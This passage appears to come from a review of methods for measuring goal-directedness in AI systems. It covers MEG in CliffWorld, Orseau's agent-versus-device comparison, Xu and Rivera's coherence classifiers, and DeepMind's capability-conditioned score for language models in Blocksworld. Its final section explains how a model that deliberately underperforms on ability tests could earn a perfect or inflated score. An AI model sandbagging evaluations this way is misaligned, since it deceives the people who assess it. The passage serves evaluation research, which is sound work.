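In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used policies that make a random move with probability ε and the best move otherwise. They varied ε from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Error rate ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
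| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should, because a policy that nearly always moves at random does not look goal-directed towards any utility function of the squares.

The first drop in score is surprisingly large. The optimal policy for the single goal square scores 37.8 on known-utility MEG, while a policy that moves at random one time in ten scores 2.4, which is 94% lower. MacDermott and colleagues do not comment on this drop. The errors alone don't make the policy unpredictable enough to explain it. With four moves available, a forecaster who knew exactly how the agent makes mistakes would still get about 75% of the maximum score.

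A likely cause is the way MEG models mistakes. Its model agents make small mistakes often and large ones very rarely, whereas these policies make both equally often. Suppose that a single decision has four options. The best loses no reward, two others lose 1 each, and the last, a fall from the cliff, loses 10. An agent with an error rate of 0.1 takes each of the three bad options 2.5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.3. The model agent with the same average loss makes one of the two smaller mistakes 30% of the time and falls about once in seven million decisions. It describes the real agent poorly, because the real agent chooses the best option more often but also falls far more often. MEG is 0.57 nats, compared with 1.39 for a flawless agent and 1.04 for a forecast based on the true error rates.

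In this example the mismatch raises the loss from 25% to 59%, still well short of 94%. It is again conjecture that the effect is large enough in CliffWorld, where one mistake can lead to others. The unknown-utility scores fit the idea fairly well. A fitted utility function can make all mistakes about equally bad, and at an error rate of 0.1 the fitted score is 76% of its value for the optimal policy. At higher error rates, though, it falls faster than the errors alone would predict. There may also be more mundane explanations. For an optimal policy the best β is infinite, so the reported score depends on when the search stopped, and the two experiments may have used episodes of different lengths. The paper leaves such settings to the accompanying code.

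The two scores differ greatly for the same agent. At an error rate of 0.1, a typical run is about 11 times as probable under the best model of an agent seeking the true reward as under random moves. Under the fitted utility function, it is about 200 billion times as probable as under random moves. A quoted MEG score is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it uses the true reward or the fitted utility function.

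In the last rows, known-utility MEG unexpectedly rises from 0.001 to 0.008 as the error rate increases from 0.8 to 0.9. This might be numerical error. But the score is unsigned, so it also rises when a policy does *worse* than random, and an agent that only partly follows a route to a goal beside a cliff could plausibly do worse than one that moves at random. The signed variant would show which explanation is right.

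A more important gap is that every policy in these experiments either seeks the goal or mixes goal-seeking with randomness. MacDermott and colleagues did not score an agent with a fixed but pointless routine, such as pacing between two squares in open floor. A utility function that rewards those two squares would predict the agent's moves quite well, so the agent might get a high unknown-utility score. The experiments show that MEG can distinguish a competent goal-seeker from a random agent, but not that it can distinguish a goal-seeker from an agent that follows a fixed routine.

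### What the calculation requires

MacDermott and colleagues ran everything on a personal laptop. For each trial value of β, the algorithm recalculates the value of every move in every state. This takes little computation with 40 squares, and would still take little in a maze of a few hundred.

The exact method is infeasible if the state is a piece of text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of only ten tokens. An analyst would have to estimate the values from samples or with another approximation, and MacDermott and colleagues say the result would be only an approximate lower bound. Since the exact method was off by several nats in a grid of 40 squares, it would be hard to know how much to trust a low score from a much larger environment.

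The need to run other policies in the environment may be just as big an obstacle. Running them is easy in a grid world. For the content recommender suspected of influencing its users, it would mean trying other recommendation policies on real people or building a trustworthy simulation of those people. An outside auditor with only the company's logs could not calculate the score.

### Attempts on trained networks

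As of October 2026, there seems to be no published MEG score for a trained neural network or for any environment larger than CliffWorld, although an obscure one would be easy to miss.

Arghal and colleagues came closest to calculating MEG for a real network in a grid world. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares, with ten runs in each maze. They cite MEG, but they scored behaviour by the share of moves that were optimal, the randomness of the moves, and the distance between the model's move probabilities and those of an optimal policy. They could probably have calculated known-utility MEG as well, since the mazes are small and have simple rules. That would have let them compare a real network with the constructed policies in CliffWorld.

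Other researchers use different measures. Xu and Rivera use classifiers in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the MEG paper, also changed his approach for language models. His 2025 paper with Gârbacea and colleagues, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticises MEG and similar measures for equating goal-directedness with task performance and ignoring differences in capability.

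MacDermott and colleagues had planned to apply MEG to the inside of a network, using utility functions that take its internal activations as input. If some activations track the distance to the cheese, for example, a utility function of those activations might predict the agent's moves without the analyst having to guess in advance that cheese was the relevant variable. But this could make the scores trivial again. A language model reads its own earlier output, so its activations record the action it has just taken. A sufficiently flexible utility function could reward that action, and every deterministic policy would again get the maximum score. The analyst would need a principled way to decide which activations the utility function may use.

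## Scores that weigh goal-seeking against a rival explanation

Because MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, other researchers have proposed scores that compare the goal with a stronger rival explanation. One score uses a simple machine that reacts to its surroundings, and another uses a policy picked at random from all possible policies.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also start from Dennett. An observer watches a system and considers two kinds of description. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* picks outputs that maximise some utility function. The observer gives each kind a prior probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule:

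P(agent | behaviour) = P_agent / (P_agent + P_device)

P_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all candidate agents, and P_device is the same average over all candidate devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the contents of the cell ahead and to their own last move. This gives 24 possible situations and about 10^14 ways to assign one of four moves to each. If the system is a device, the observer has to estimate its behaviour from its past moves. The observer gives a move the probability (times the system has made this move in this situation + 1) / (previous visits to this situation + 4). This is 1/4 in a new situation, and 2/3 for a move the system has made on all five previous visits.

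Each candidate agent has one of the balloons as its goal. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the other moves, so all mistakes are equally likely, however serious, whereas MEG's model agents rarely make serious ones. The observer doesn't know ε either, and averages over every value from 0 to 1. If there is a single best move at each step, ten perfect moves in a row have a probability of 1/11, compared with about one in a million under random guessing. One mistake among the ten moves lowers the 1/11 to 1/330.

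This averaging is an important difference from MEG, which picks the best-fitting utility function and β after seeing the behaviour, with no penalty for the choice. With averaging, each extra goal or error rate that the observer allows takes some probability away from the others. A goal can therefore predict worse than random guessing, which is impossible under MEG.

The table below shows the results for six trajectories. The middle columns give −ln(probability) in nats, so lower is better, and the difference between them determines the odds.

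| Trajectory | As a device | As an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
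| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The first two rows show the main advance over MEG. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the moves of the system that turns at walls very well without any goal, although someone could also describe that system as wanting to avoid walls. For the 25-step run in circles, the agent description did worse than random guessing, which has a loss of 34.7 nats.

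The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds in favor of an agent are about a hundred times higher for it than for the direct walk to the magenta balloon. The odds measure how much evidence the observer has, and a long, inefficient route to a hard-to-reach place can provide more evidence than a short, optimal one.

In the fifth trajectory, the system seemed to head for one balloon and then switch to another. Orseau and colleagues allowed for this by letting the candidate agents change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step *t*. Without that allowance, the agent description takes 92.1 nats instead of 30.3, and the odds favor a device by about a trillion to one. Changing the list of candidate agents can therefore reverse an overwhelming verdict. The list of devices presumably matters as much, and these devices were very short-sighted.

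The formula has another weakness when moves are random. Guessing at random gives a log loss of 138.6 nats over those 100 steps. Both descriptions did worse than that, but the formula still divides all of the probability between them. If the observer had also considered a purely random system, and given each of the three an equal prior, the random system would have received about 95% of the probability.

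Orseau and colleagues say explicitly that the label "agent" doesn't imply that anything inside the system searches for routes. They mention AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose policy network plays at a high level even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts well. In the comparison cases, the planner and the lookup table copied from it would both count as agents.

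### Simplicity as a cure for triviality

The experiments allowed only four goals, all with equal weight, to avoid trivial ones. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues propose a *simplicity prior*, which weights a utility function by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe it in some programming language. They apply the same rule to devices.

The lookup table for a 15-by-15 grid, with four possible moves for each square, takes up to 450 bits to write out. Naming one square as the goal takes about 8 bits, plus a little for the instruction to reach it. If a goal square accounts for all the moves, the goal is by far the shorter description. If the moves are arbitrary, Shah's utility function, which rewards exactly those moves, has to contain the whole table, so it also takes about 450 bits and has no advantage over the device explanation. The observer is then roughly undecided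 about whether a twitching creature wants to twitch.

This answers the triviality problem, but only because the agent's description length leaves out planning. The 8 bits name a square, and turning a square into moves also takes a map and a planning procedure. Orseau and colleagues recognise a version of this difficulty. If devices can be any computer program, some of them are planners with a goal written in, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner. In a programming language with a built-in planning command, that would be only a few bits, and the observer could hardly ever favour an agent.

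They suggest also penalising devices for computation time, which would again count against devices that plan. But then everything may look like an agent, because agents would still incur no penalty for planning. To compensate, they propose penalising utility functions more heavily, with a weight such as 2^(−2ℓ). They don't derive the factor of 2, and they didn't test either prior in their experiments.

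Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a related score, which Xu and Rivera summarise. For a given utility function, the calculation starts with the simplest policy that does at least as well as the system. It then subtracts the complexity of the utility function and the assumed environment from the complexity of that policy. The score is the maximum value of this difference. It is large when a simple goal requires complicated behaviour, and near zero for a twitching creature, whose goal is as complicated as its movements. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it involves searching over all utility functions and finding the length of the shortest program for each policy.

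### Picking a reward against picking a policy

Xu and Rivera, in work for a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, deal with triviality by counting, since some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others. Forum posts that preceded the paper called the resulting score *coherence*. It compares ways of drawing a policy at random:

- **Uniform policy sampling** picks an action at random for each state and then keeps it fixed.
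- **Uniform reward sampling** picks a random reward between −1 and 1 for each state or each transition, and then takes a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards.
- **Uniform sparsity sampling** does the same but gives rewards to only some of the states or transitions, with the rest at or near zero.

The score of a policy is its probability under reward sampling divided by its probability under policy sampling. If someone flips a coin to decide which method to use and shows an observer only the policy, the observer's posterior probability *p* for reward sampling satisfies

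score = p / (1 − p).

One of the smallest possible examples is a mouse in a house with two rooms, A and B. In each room it can stay or switch, so it has four policies. Each room has its own random reward, which the mouse receives for every moment it spends there. Unless the rewards are tied, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. Each room is equally likely to be the better one.

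| In A | In B | Result | Reward sampling | Policy sampling | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Switch | Settles in A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Switch | Stay | Settles in B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Stay | Stay | Remains where it started | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Switch | Switch | Paces forever | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

For the first policy, the posterior is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the score is 2. In a house with three rooms, each one step from the others, the same reasoning gives a posterior of 0.9, because only 3 of the 27 policies go straight to a favourite room and stay there. The highest possible value depends on the environment, as MEG's maximum does.

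The mouse's pacing is a fixed but pointless routine, a kind nobody tested in CliffWorld, and here it correctly gets zero. That result depends on attaching rewards to rooms, whereas Xu and Rivera's formal definition attaches them to transitions, so walking from A to B can be rewarding in itself. For a mouse patient enough to ignore one-off losses, pacing is then optimal whenever the average of the two walking rewards exceeds both staying rewards, which happens with probability 7/24. The posterior for pacing rises from 0 to 0.54 and the posterior for settling falls from 0.67 to 0.59, which removes most of the contrast between the purposeful and pointless policies.

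Now suppose the mouse follows a card that reads "in A, switch; in B, stay", without comparing any outcomes. This rule is the second policy in the table, so the posterior is 2/3, the same as for a mouse that inspects both rooms and works out which is better.

The choice of rival explanation also limits what the score can show. Policy sampling produces fixed rules, so it represents a bundle of heuristics better than MEG's random baseline does. But those rules are arbitrary, whereas training selects a network's heuristics because they earn reward. A bundle of well-trained heuristics would look much more like a reward-sampled policy than an arbitrary one, so a high score can't rule out learned heuristics, though it can rule out untrained rules.

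### Estimating the score with a classifier

Calculating the score directly would require finding the share of all reward functions for which a policy is optimal. Xu and Rivera instead generate policies by both methods, train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy, and use its output as the posterior *p*.

They first did this in small environments with ten states and four actions, where every action has a certain result and every state has an action that leaves the system where it is. An environment of this size has about a million policies. They generated 10,000 environments, found optimal policies for half of them using sparse rewards, and picked policies at random for the other half. The classifiers were a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the researchers tried several sets of features:

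- the raw policy, together with the map of the environment
- how long the policy takes to enter a loop, and how long the loop is
- how many states the policy could move to directly from the states it visits, and whether it stays in place forever

Staying in place (a *self-loop*) was the most useful feature, followed by the number of available exits and then the distance to a loop. Reward-sampled policies had fewer self-loops and more exits, as expected, because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, while an optimal policy benefits from stopping only where the rewards are good. Xu and Rivera connect these features to earlier theoretical work on power-seeking, in which optimal policies tend to keep many options available.

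The paper shows accuracy only in charts. Combining features improved accuracy by 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network was barely more accurate than the logistic regression. The classifiers also failed to separate sparse rewards from ordinary ones. The sparse rewards in this experiment were not very sparse, because the number of rewarded transitions was chosen at random between one and all of them, so about half had rewards on average.

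The score may also have little to detect in environments where actions have random results. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions in such environments and found that no optimal policy came up more than three times, a distribution they describe as roughly uniform. If these environments also had ten states, 10,000 draws from a million equally likely policies would give much the same result.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

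The next test used Taxi, a standard practice environment with 500 states and six actions, where a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop them at the right place. Finding exactly optimal policies was no longer practical, so Xu and Rivera trained policies with Q-learning, which builds a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. They trained 50 policies on random rewards for all states and 50 on random rewards for 1% of states. A graph neural network learned to tell the two groups apart fairly well.

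It is harder to tell whether such classifiers detect goal-directedness or something correlated with it. Xu and Rivera tested them on policies unlike those in the training data.

The classifier rated policies trained on Taxi's real reward as strongly reward-sampled, as expected. The researchers then used these policies to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating possible futures. They expected the resulting policies to score higher, but the scores were about the same, with less confidence. The original policies read the best action off a table, so this is close to a direct test of a planner against a lookup table, and the classifier's scores did not distinguish the two.

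In another test, the researchers made each policy move in about half of the places where it had stayed put. This should have made the policies worse at remaining in rewarding states, but their scores went up.

The most damaging test used a definition by John Wentworth, another safety researcher. He considers a policy coherent if someone could assign values to the states such that the policy always moves towards higher value, with no payoffs along the way. The mouse that paces between two rooms fails, because B would have to be worth both more and less than A. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each Taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which made the policies incoherent in Wentworth's sense, but the scores hardly changed. An earlier forum post about the project had counted a similar test as a success.

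They then swapped the actions in pairs, which in Taxi exchanges north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The scores still didn't change. A taxi with swapped actions stays put about as often as before, and the researchers concluded that the classifiers were responding to something like how often a policy stays put. They call the Taxi results inconclusive and put them in an appendix. They also note that Wentworth's definition may be too strict, but a measure of goal-directedness should still change when a taxi reverses all its directions.

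### Attempts on language models

The forum posts had proposed using the method to find out whether training on human feedback makes language models more coherent. A classifier that takes in the whole map of states can't do this, because there are far too many possible texts. Xu and Rivera used the model's internal activations instead.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For one version, they computed the loss on every token, which they called a dense loss. For the others, they used only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per text, as an analogue of sparse reward. They then trained a classifier to recognise from a model's activations which kind of training it had received, and tested the classifier on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It ranked the one-token models as the most sparse, then the ten-token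 models, then the dense ones. They report an accuracy of over 70% for the dense loss.

In a further test, the classifier labelled a model trained with direct preference optimisation as sparse about 66% of the time. This training uses pairs of better and worse answers, so it gives one signal per text. Xu and Rivera call the result tentative. They acknowledge that their classifiers may be detecting quirks of the fine-tuning process, and that they have not shown that their method works on other types of model.

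Rajcic and Søgaard object that methods like this rely on the classifier generalising from examples of supposedly goal-directed systems. They also think this method, like MEG, has difficulty telling closely related goals apart.

The examples themselves have a more basic problem. The expected error on a randomly chosen token equals the average error over all tokens, so the sparse and dense versions were learning to do essentially the same thing, and the sparse ones just had a noisier signal. A classifier that tells them apart has detected how much feedback each model received, which may have nothing to do with the model's goals. A fairer experiment would give all the models the same amount of feedback, but train some to bring about a particular outcome and others to copy a fixed set of responses.

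## Whether language models use their full abilities on an assigned task

Everitt and colleagues wanted a score for language models that, unlike MEG, doesn't depend on the model's skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". By this definition, a model with modest abilities that uses them fully is more goal-directed than a very able model that uses only some of its abilities.

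### Dividing by what the model could have achieved

Their score, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is a fraction:

GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

- *Actual* is the model's average return on the task, meaning the total reward it collects.
- *Random* is the average return of a policy that picks every action with equal probability.
- *Achievable* is the best average return of any policy that has the model's measured abilities.

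A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that performs at chance scores 0. A negative score means the model does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Two random blocks average 15 cm together, and the two tallest average 17 cm. The returns of the two models below are invented:

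| Model | Achievable | Actual | Share of a perfect result | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but careless | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Less able, fully applied | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.60 | 1 |

The two models build equally tall towers, so any score based only on tower height is the same for both. Their GD scores differ because GD divides by 1.8 cm for one model and by 1.2 cm for the other.

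The formula is undefined for a system with no relevant ability, because the system's achievable return equals the random return and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. The random agent among the comparison cases therefore gets no GD score, unless it has an ability it isn't using.

### Estimating the achievable return

The achievable return is the difficult part to measure, because nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing a model's abilities one at a time on small subtasks, then simulating how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task.

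The tests take place in Blocksworld, an environment that a model controls by writing short commands. One command measures a block's height and returns the true height plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The instructions include a warning about the noise and a note that repeated readings help, and they set no limit on the number of readings.

The tower example above is their Information Gathering task. The only ability it calls for is estimating a block's height, so the researchers test that separately. In one such test, Gemini 1.5 Flash took readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm and submitted their average, 9.26 cm. The true height was 9.46 cm, which gives an error of −0.20 cm. The simulation then uses a model's collected errors as follows:

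1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs on the tower task, along with the height of the tower it built.
2. For each block, draw one of the model's errors at random and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks with the highest estimates, and record the sum of their true heights. This is one sample of the achievable return.
4. Choose two blocks at random and record their sum as well.

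The researchers repeat this 10,000 times and put the averages into the formula. Suppose, for example, that the true heights are 9.6, 8.4, 8.1 and 5.8 cm and the errors are +0.2, −0.5, +0.3 and −0.2. The estimates are then 9.8, 7.9, 8.4 and 5.6, so the simulated model stacks the blocks that are really 9.6 and 8.1 cm tall. The tower is 17.7 cm tall, when 18.0 was possible. The missing 3 mm don't lower the model's GD, because they come from its limited skill at measuring.

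A commenter on *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, found it unclear how this could work for a task with a single subtask. The simulation uses one estimate per block and assumes that any model can then pick the two highest numbers.

Three other tasks use more abilities. Cognitive Effort gives the model the blocks' heights and asks it to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. Four blocks allow 7 divisions and five allow 15. The researchers record how many divisions the model lists when they keep asking for another, how accurately it calculates the shorter tower's height, and how well it picks the best division from a finished list. The simulation draws that many divisions at random, adds calculation errors, picks the division with the tallest calculated shorter tower, and applies a selection error. A real model may well generate balanced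 divisions before lopsided ones, in which case the simulation would underestimate the achievable return and overestimate GD.

In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the two towers move by move. The environment replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia extract to 20% of the updates. The Combined task also hides the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

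### Results for eight models

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models from Google (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They used three, four and five blocks and ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask. They discarded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, and left out models that did not understand a task.

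Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to score slightly below 1 on the Information Gathering and Combined tasks, though the researchers were not certain. The paper gives the scores only in charts. According to *GDM paper*, those two models score above 95% and GPT-4 scores above 70%, so the test is "mostly saturated" and could not show whether later models are more goal-directed.

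The clearest behavioural finding is that every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, then went ahead without them and built a suboptimal tower.

Taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In another run, on the tallest-tower task, the same model measured two short-looking blocks once each and two tall-looking ones four times each, and built the best possible tower. It did not need precise heights for the short ones. Everitt and colleagues reply that taking fewer readings would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but that most did not.

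A rough calculation for four blocks suggests that a model which measures each block once and stacks the two with the highest readings would average about 16.8 cm in this task, out of a possible 17. Measuring every block a second time would add only about a millimetre. A model with perfect measuring ability could therefore measure each block just once and still get a GD of about 0.9. Much lower scores need another explanation, such as leaving some blocks unmeasured or stacking the wrong ones. High scores are also weaker evidence of full effort than they look, because extra measuring barely improves the result. The Combined task is probably more demanding, since the best way to divide the blocks can depend on small differences in height.

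The results show that GD differs from performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it, because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers in isolation but no better than the others at the whole task, so their GD was lower. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether models are less impatient with subtasks at the end of a task than with those at the start, such as measuring.

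The models also came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model that depends only partly on the task. This matters to them because most tasks don't divide neatly into subtasks, so they would have to use GD on the tasks that do to estimate it on the rest. But the four tasks share an environment and several subtasks, which could also explain the similar rankings. The researchers say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

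### Persistence and encouragement

As a check, Everitt and colleagues borrowed two ideas from the study of human motivation. In one test, the model must build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower falls when it reaches a certain height, and the model can either start again or give up. In the other, the model's only task is to estimate a single height, and the researchers count how many readings the model takes. This resembles a psychological test in which people can stop whenever they like and each further effort brings them less benefit.

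Both checks ranked the models roughly as GD did, with exceptions. The falling-tower check did not fit for the three Gemini models, out of eight tested, and the number of readings did not fit for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agreement also depends on using the median number of readings. The mean showed much less of a trend because some models, especially the weaker ones, get stuck repeating the same command, which looks like great persistence but isn't deliberate. The paper acknowledges that the count can't distinguish habit from deliberate effort, so it is of limited use in telling an internal optimiser from a bundle of heuristics.

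They also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measured abilities would allow. It was still one of the two models that scored closest to 1, which may be a matter of scale. If a model could come within 0.05 cm of the best tower but falls 0.2 cm short, its losses are four times as large as they need to be, yet its GD with four blocks is still 0.92.

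Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested encouragement more widely in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They put ten prefixes in front of a varied set of tasks for five models about as old as those in the GD study. The prefixes ranged from a promised $1,000 reward to a warning that trying hard was pointless. The discouraging prefixes reliably reduced performance, response length and effort (as graded by another language model). The encouraging ones had mixed effects.

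Encouragement would have little effect on a model already doing its best, so this result fits with high GD scores. It would also fit with a model that doesn't respond to money. Telling a model there is no point in trying hard is close to instructing it not to, so a model that then does less may just be doing what the user seems to want.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own motivation from 0 to 100 before each task. The ratings correlated with overall performance at about 0.33. Some of that correlation may come from the choice of tasks, because the set included counting from one to a billion, which no model is likely to rate highly or finish.

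### Other reasons for a shortfall

GD counts the entire gap between actual and achievable performance as a lack of goal-directedness. This is correct only if nothing else makes the whole task harder than its parts.

One possibility is that the model doesn't see how the parts of the task fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. In the tasks with two towers, though, every model needed a hint to reliably recognise that its first division might not be the best, so the instructions say that the problem effectively requires assessing all possible divisions. This makes a planning failure less likely, but it may also have removed some of the carelessness the task was meant to detect.

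Models may also get worse as a conversation grows longer. To test this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, asking them to estimate each block's height in turn and then build the tower. By the time the models started building, the conversation was at least as long as in the ordinary task. They generally still did better than on the ordinary task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings, and the researchers didn't run this control on the OpenAI or Anthropic models.

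The control leaves open a third explanation, that models may have trouble carrying out many steps in a row. According to *LEAD* (2026), the accuracy of language models falls rapidly over long sequences of steps, even when every step is simple. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) treats chaining steps as an ability that researchers can measure separately. It found that even large models could not chain more than six steps in a single turn when answering without writing out their reasoning.

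When the experimenter leads the model from one subtask to the next, the model might do better because it no longer has to keep track of where it is, not because it tries harder. One of the published Plan and Execute runs looks like a failure to keep track. The model correctly worked out that the tallest of three blocks should stand alone, then stacked it on another block and declared the job done. The shorter tower was 5.1 cm tall instead of 8.9 cm. Experimenters could investigate further by telling the model how many readings to take but leaving it to manage the rest of the task. If its towers became as good as the simulation predicts, the missing readings were the problem.

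The limit on how much text a model may produce also affects both halves of the comparison. Working with the firm Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that since November 2025 frontier models on cyber tasks can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before. In a study of cyber and software tasks, AISI also found that the minimum budget for success grows with the time a task takes a human. A budget that is ample for a subtask may therefore be too small for the whole task, and the resulting failure would look like low effort. Blocksworld is small enough that this was probably a minor problem in 2025, but it would matter in a realistic test of newer models.

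### Thrift and other goals

A model that does hold back may be pursuing another goal. Developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this can conflict directly with stacking blocks precisely. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for agents that explore too little. Developers typically optimise them to complete a task in as few interactions as possible, so they learn less about their surroundings.

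Everitt and colleagues reply that people and animals also always weigh the task in hand against background aims such as saving energy, and that it is still useful to know how motivated they are to do the task. This is a good defence of GD as a measure of how fully a model pursues what its user asks for, but a weaker defence of it as a measure of whether the model has goals at all, because a model that single-mindedly tries to finish early would get a low score. GD covers only the goal in the prompt, and the researchers agree that measuring directedness towards a model's own goals would be valuable too.

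GD also ignores wasted effort, because it tracks only results. A model can score 1 whether it takes five readings of each block or 500. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes agents that gather as much context as they can even for simple tasks, and raises the question of how to measure the gap between the effort a task should require and the effort an agent makes. Such a measure would complement GD.

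Among the comparison cases, GD, unlike MEG, can distinguish the able agent that makes little effort from a clumsy agent that tries hard. But GD gives the same low score to the low-effort agent and the able agent that prefers warmth if they reach the cheese equally rarely. The planner and the lookup table copied from it both perform perfectly on their grid and score 1. Everitt and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit, which is relatively insensitive to the outcome's value. GD does not test for this difference, so an agent with only well-trained habits could also score 1.

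### Counting competence as part of the goal

Some researchers choose not to separate effort from ability. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in the interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's ability to steer the world towards a particular outcome. They see it as a combination of intention and competence, and give more weight to competence because an agent too incompetent to reach its goals poses less danger.

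They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o in two simulations. In one, the model negotiates with a seller and tries to buy items for less than they are worth. In the other, it picks the most profitable set of business decisions it can afford. GPT-4o did better in most tasks. In the business simulation, GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run on average, mostly by exceeding its budget, while GPT-4o made less than one. The researchers also made two versions of five business tasks, one in which the best immediate choice was enough and another in which the model had to keep its options open for later quarters. Having to plan ahead significantly lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance, but noticeably affected GPT-4o's on only two of the five tasks.

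These are differences in skill, which GD is meant to cancel out. The interim report doesn't estimate what each model could achieve with its own abilities, so its scores are closer to the "share of a perfect result" in the table above, where the careless model and the less able one both score 0.60. Such scores are reasonable for someone who wants to know which model would be more dangerous if it had a bad goal, but they don't show whether a poor result comes from lack of skill or lack of effort.

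It can also make a competing goal look like a weakness. GPT-4o did poorly on two business tasks, one where the most profitable option was illegal and one where it went against the company's values. The researchers suspect that safety training held the model back. A low score for pursuing profit might then reflect a stronger commitment to another goal, and GD would have the same problem if the subtasks tested only the model's arithmetic. Arike and his co-authors accept that behavioural tests can't show conclusively whether a model has cognition devoted to pursuing goals, but they think such tests are enough for the threats they have in mind. Some of them later studied *goal drift*, which *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time.

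### Holding back on the ability tests

Everything in the GD formula depends on the subtasks revealing what the model can really do. Suppose that a model could build towers of 16.8 cm, but builds only 16.2. The score then depends on how it behaves while the researchers are measuring its abilities, as these invented figures show:

| Behaviour on the subtasks | Estimated achievable return | GD |
|---|---|---|
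| Uses its full ability | 16.8 cm | 0.67 |
| Holds back as much as on the whole task | 16.2 cm | 1 |
| Holds back even more | 15.9 cm | 1.33 |

The model in the middle row is as careless as the one above it, but it gets a perfect score because it is consistently careless. Researchers who saw the 1.33 would at least know that something was wrong with their estimate.

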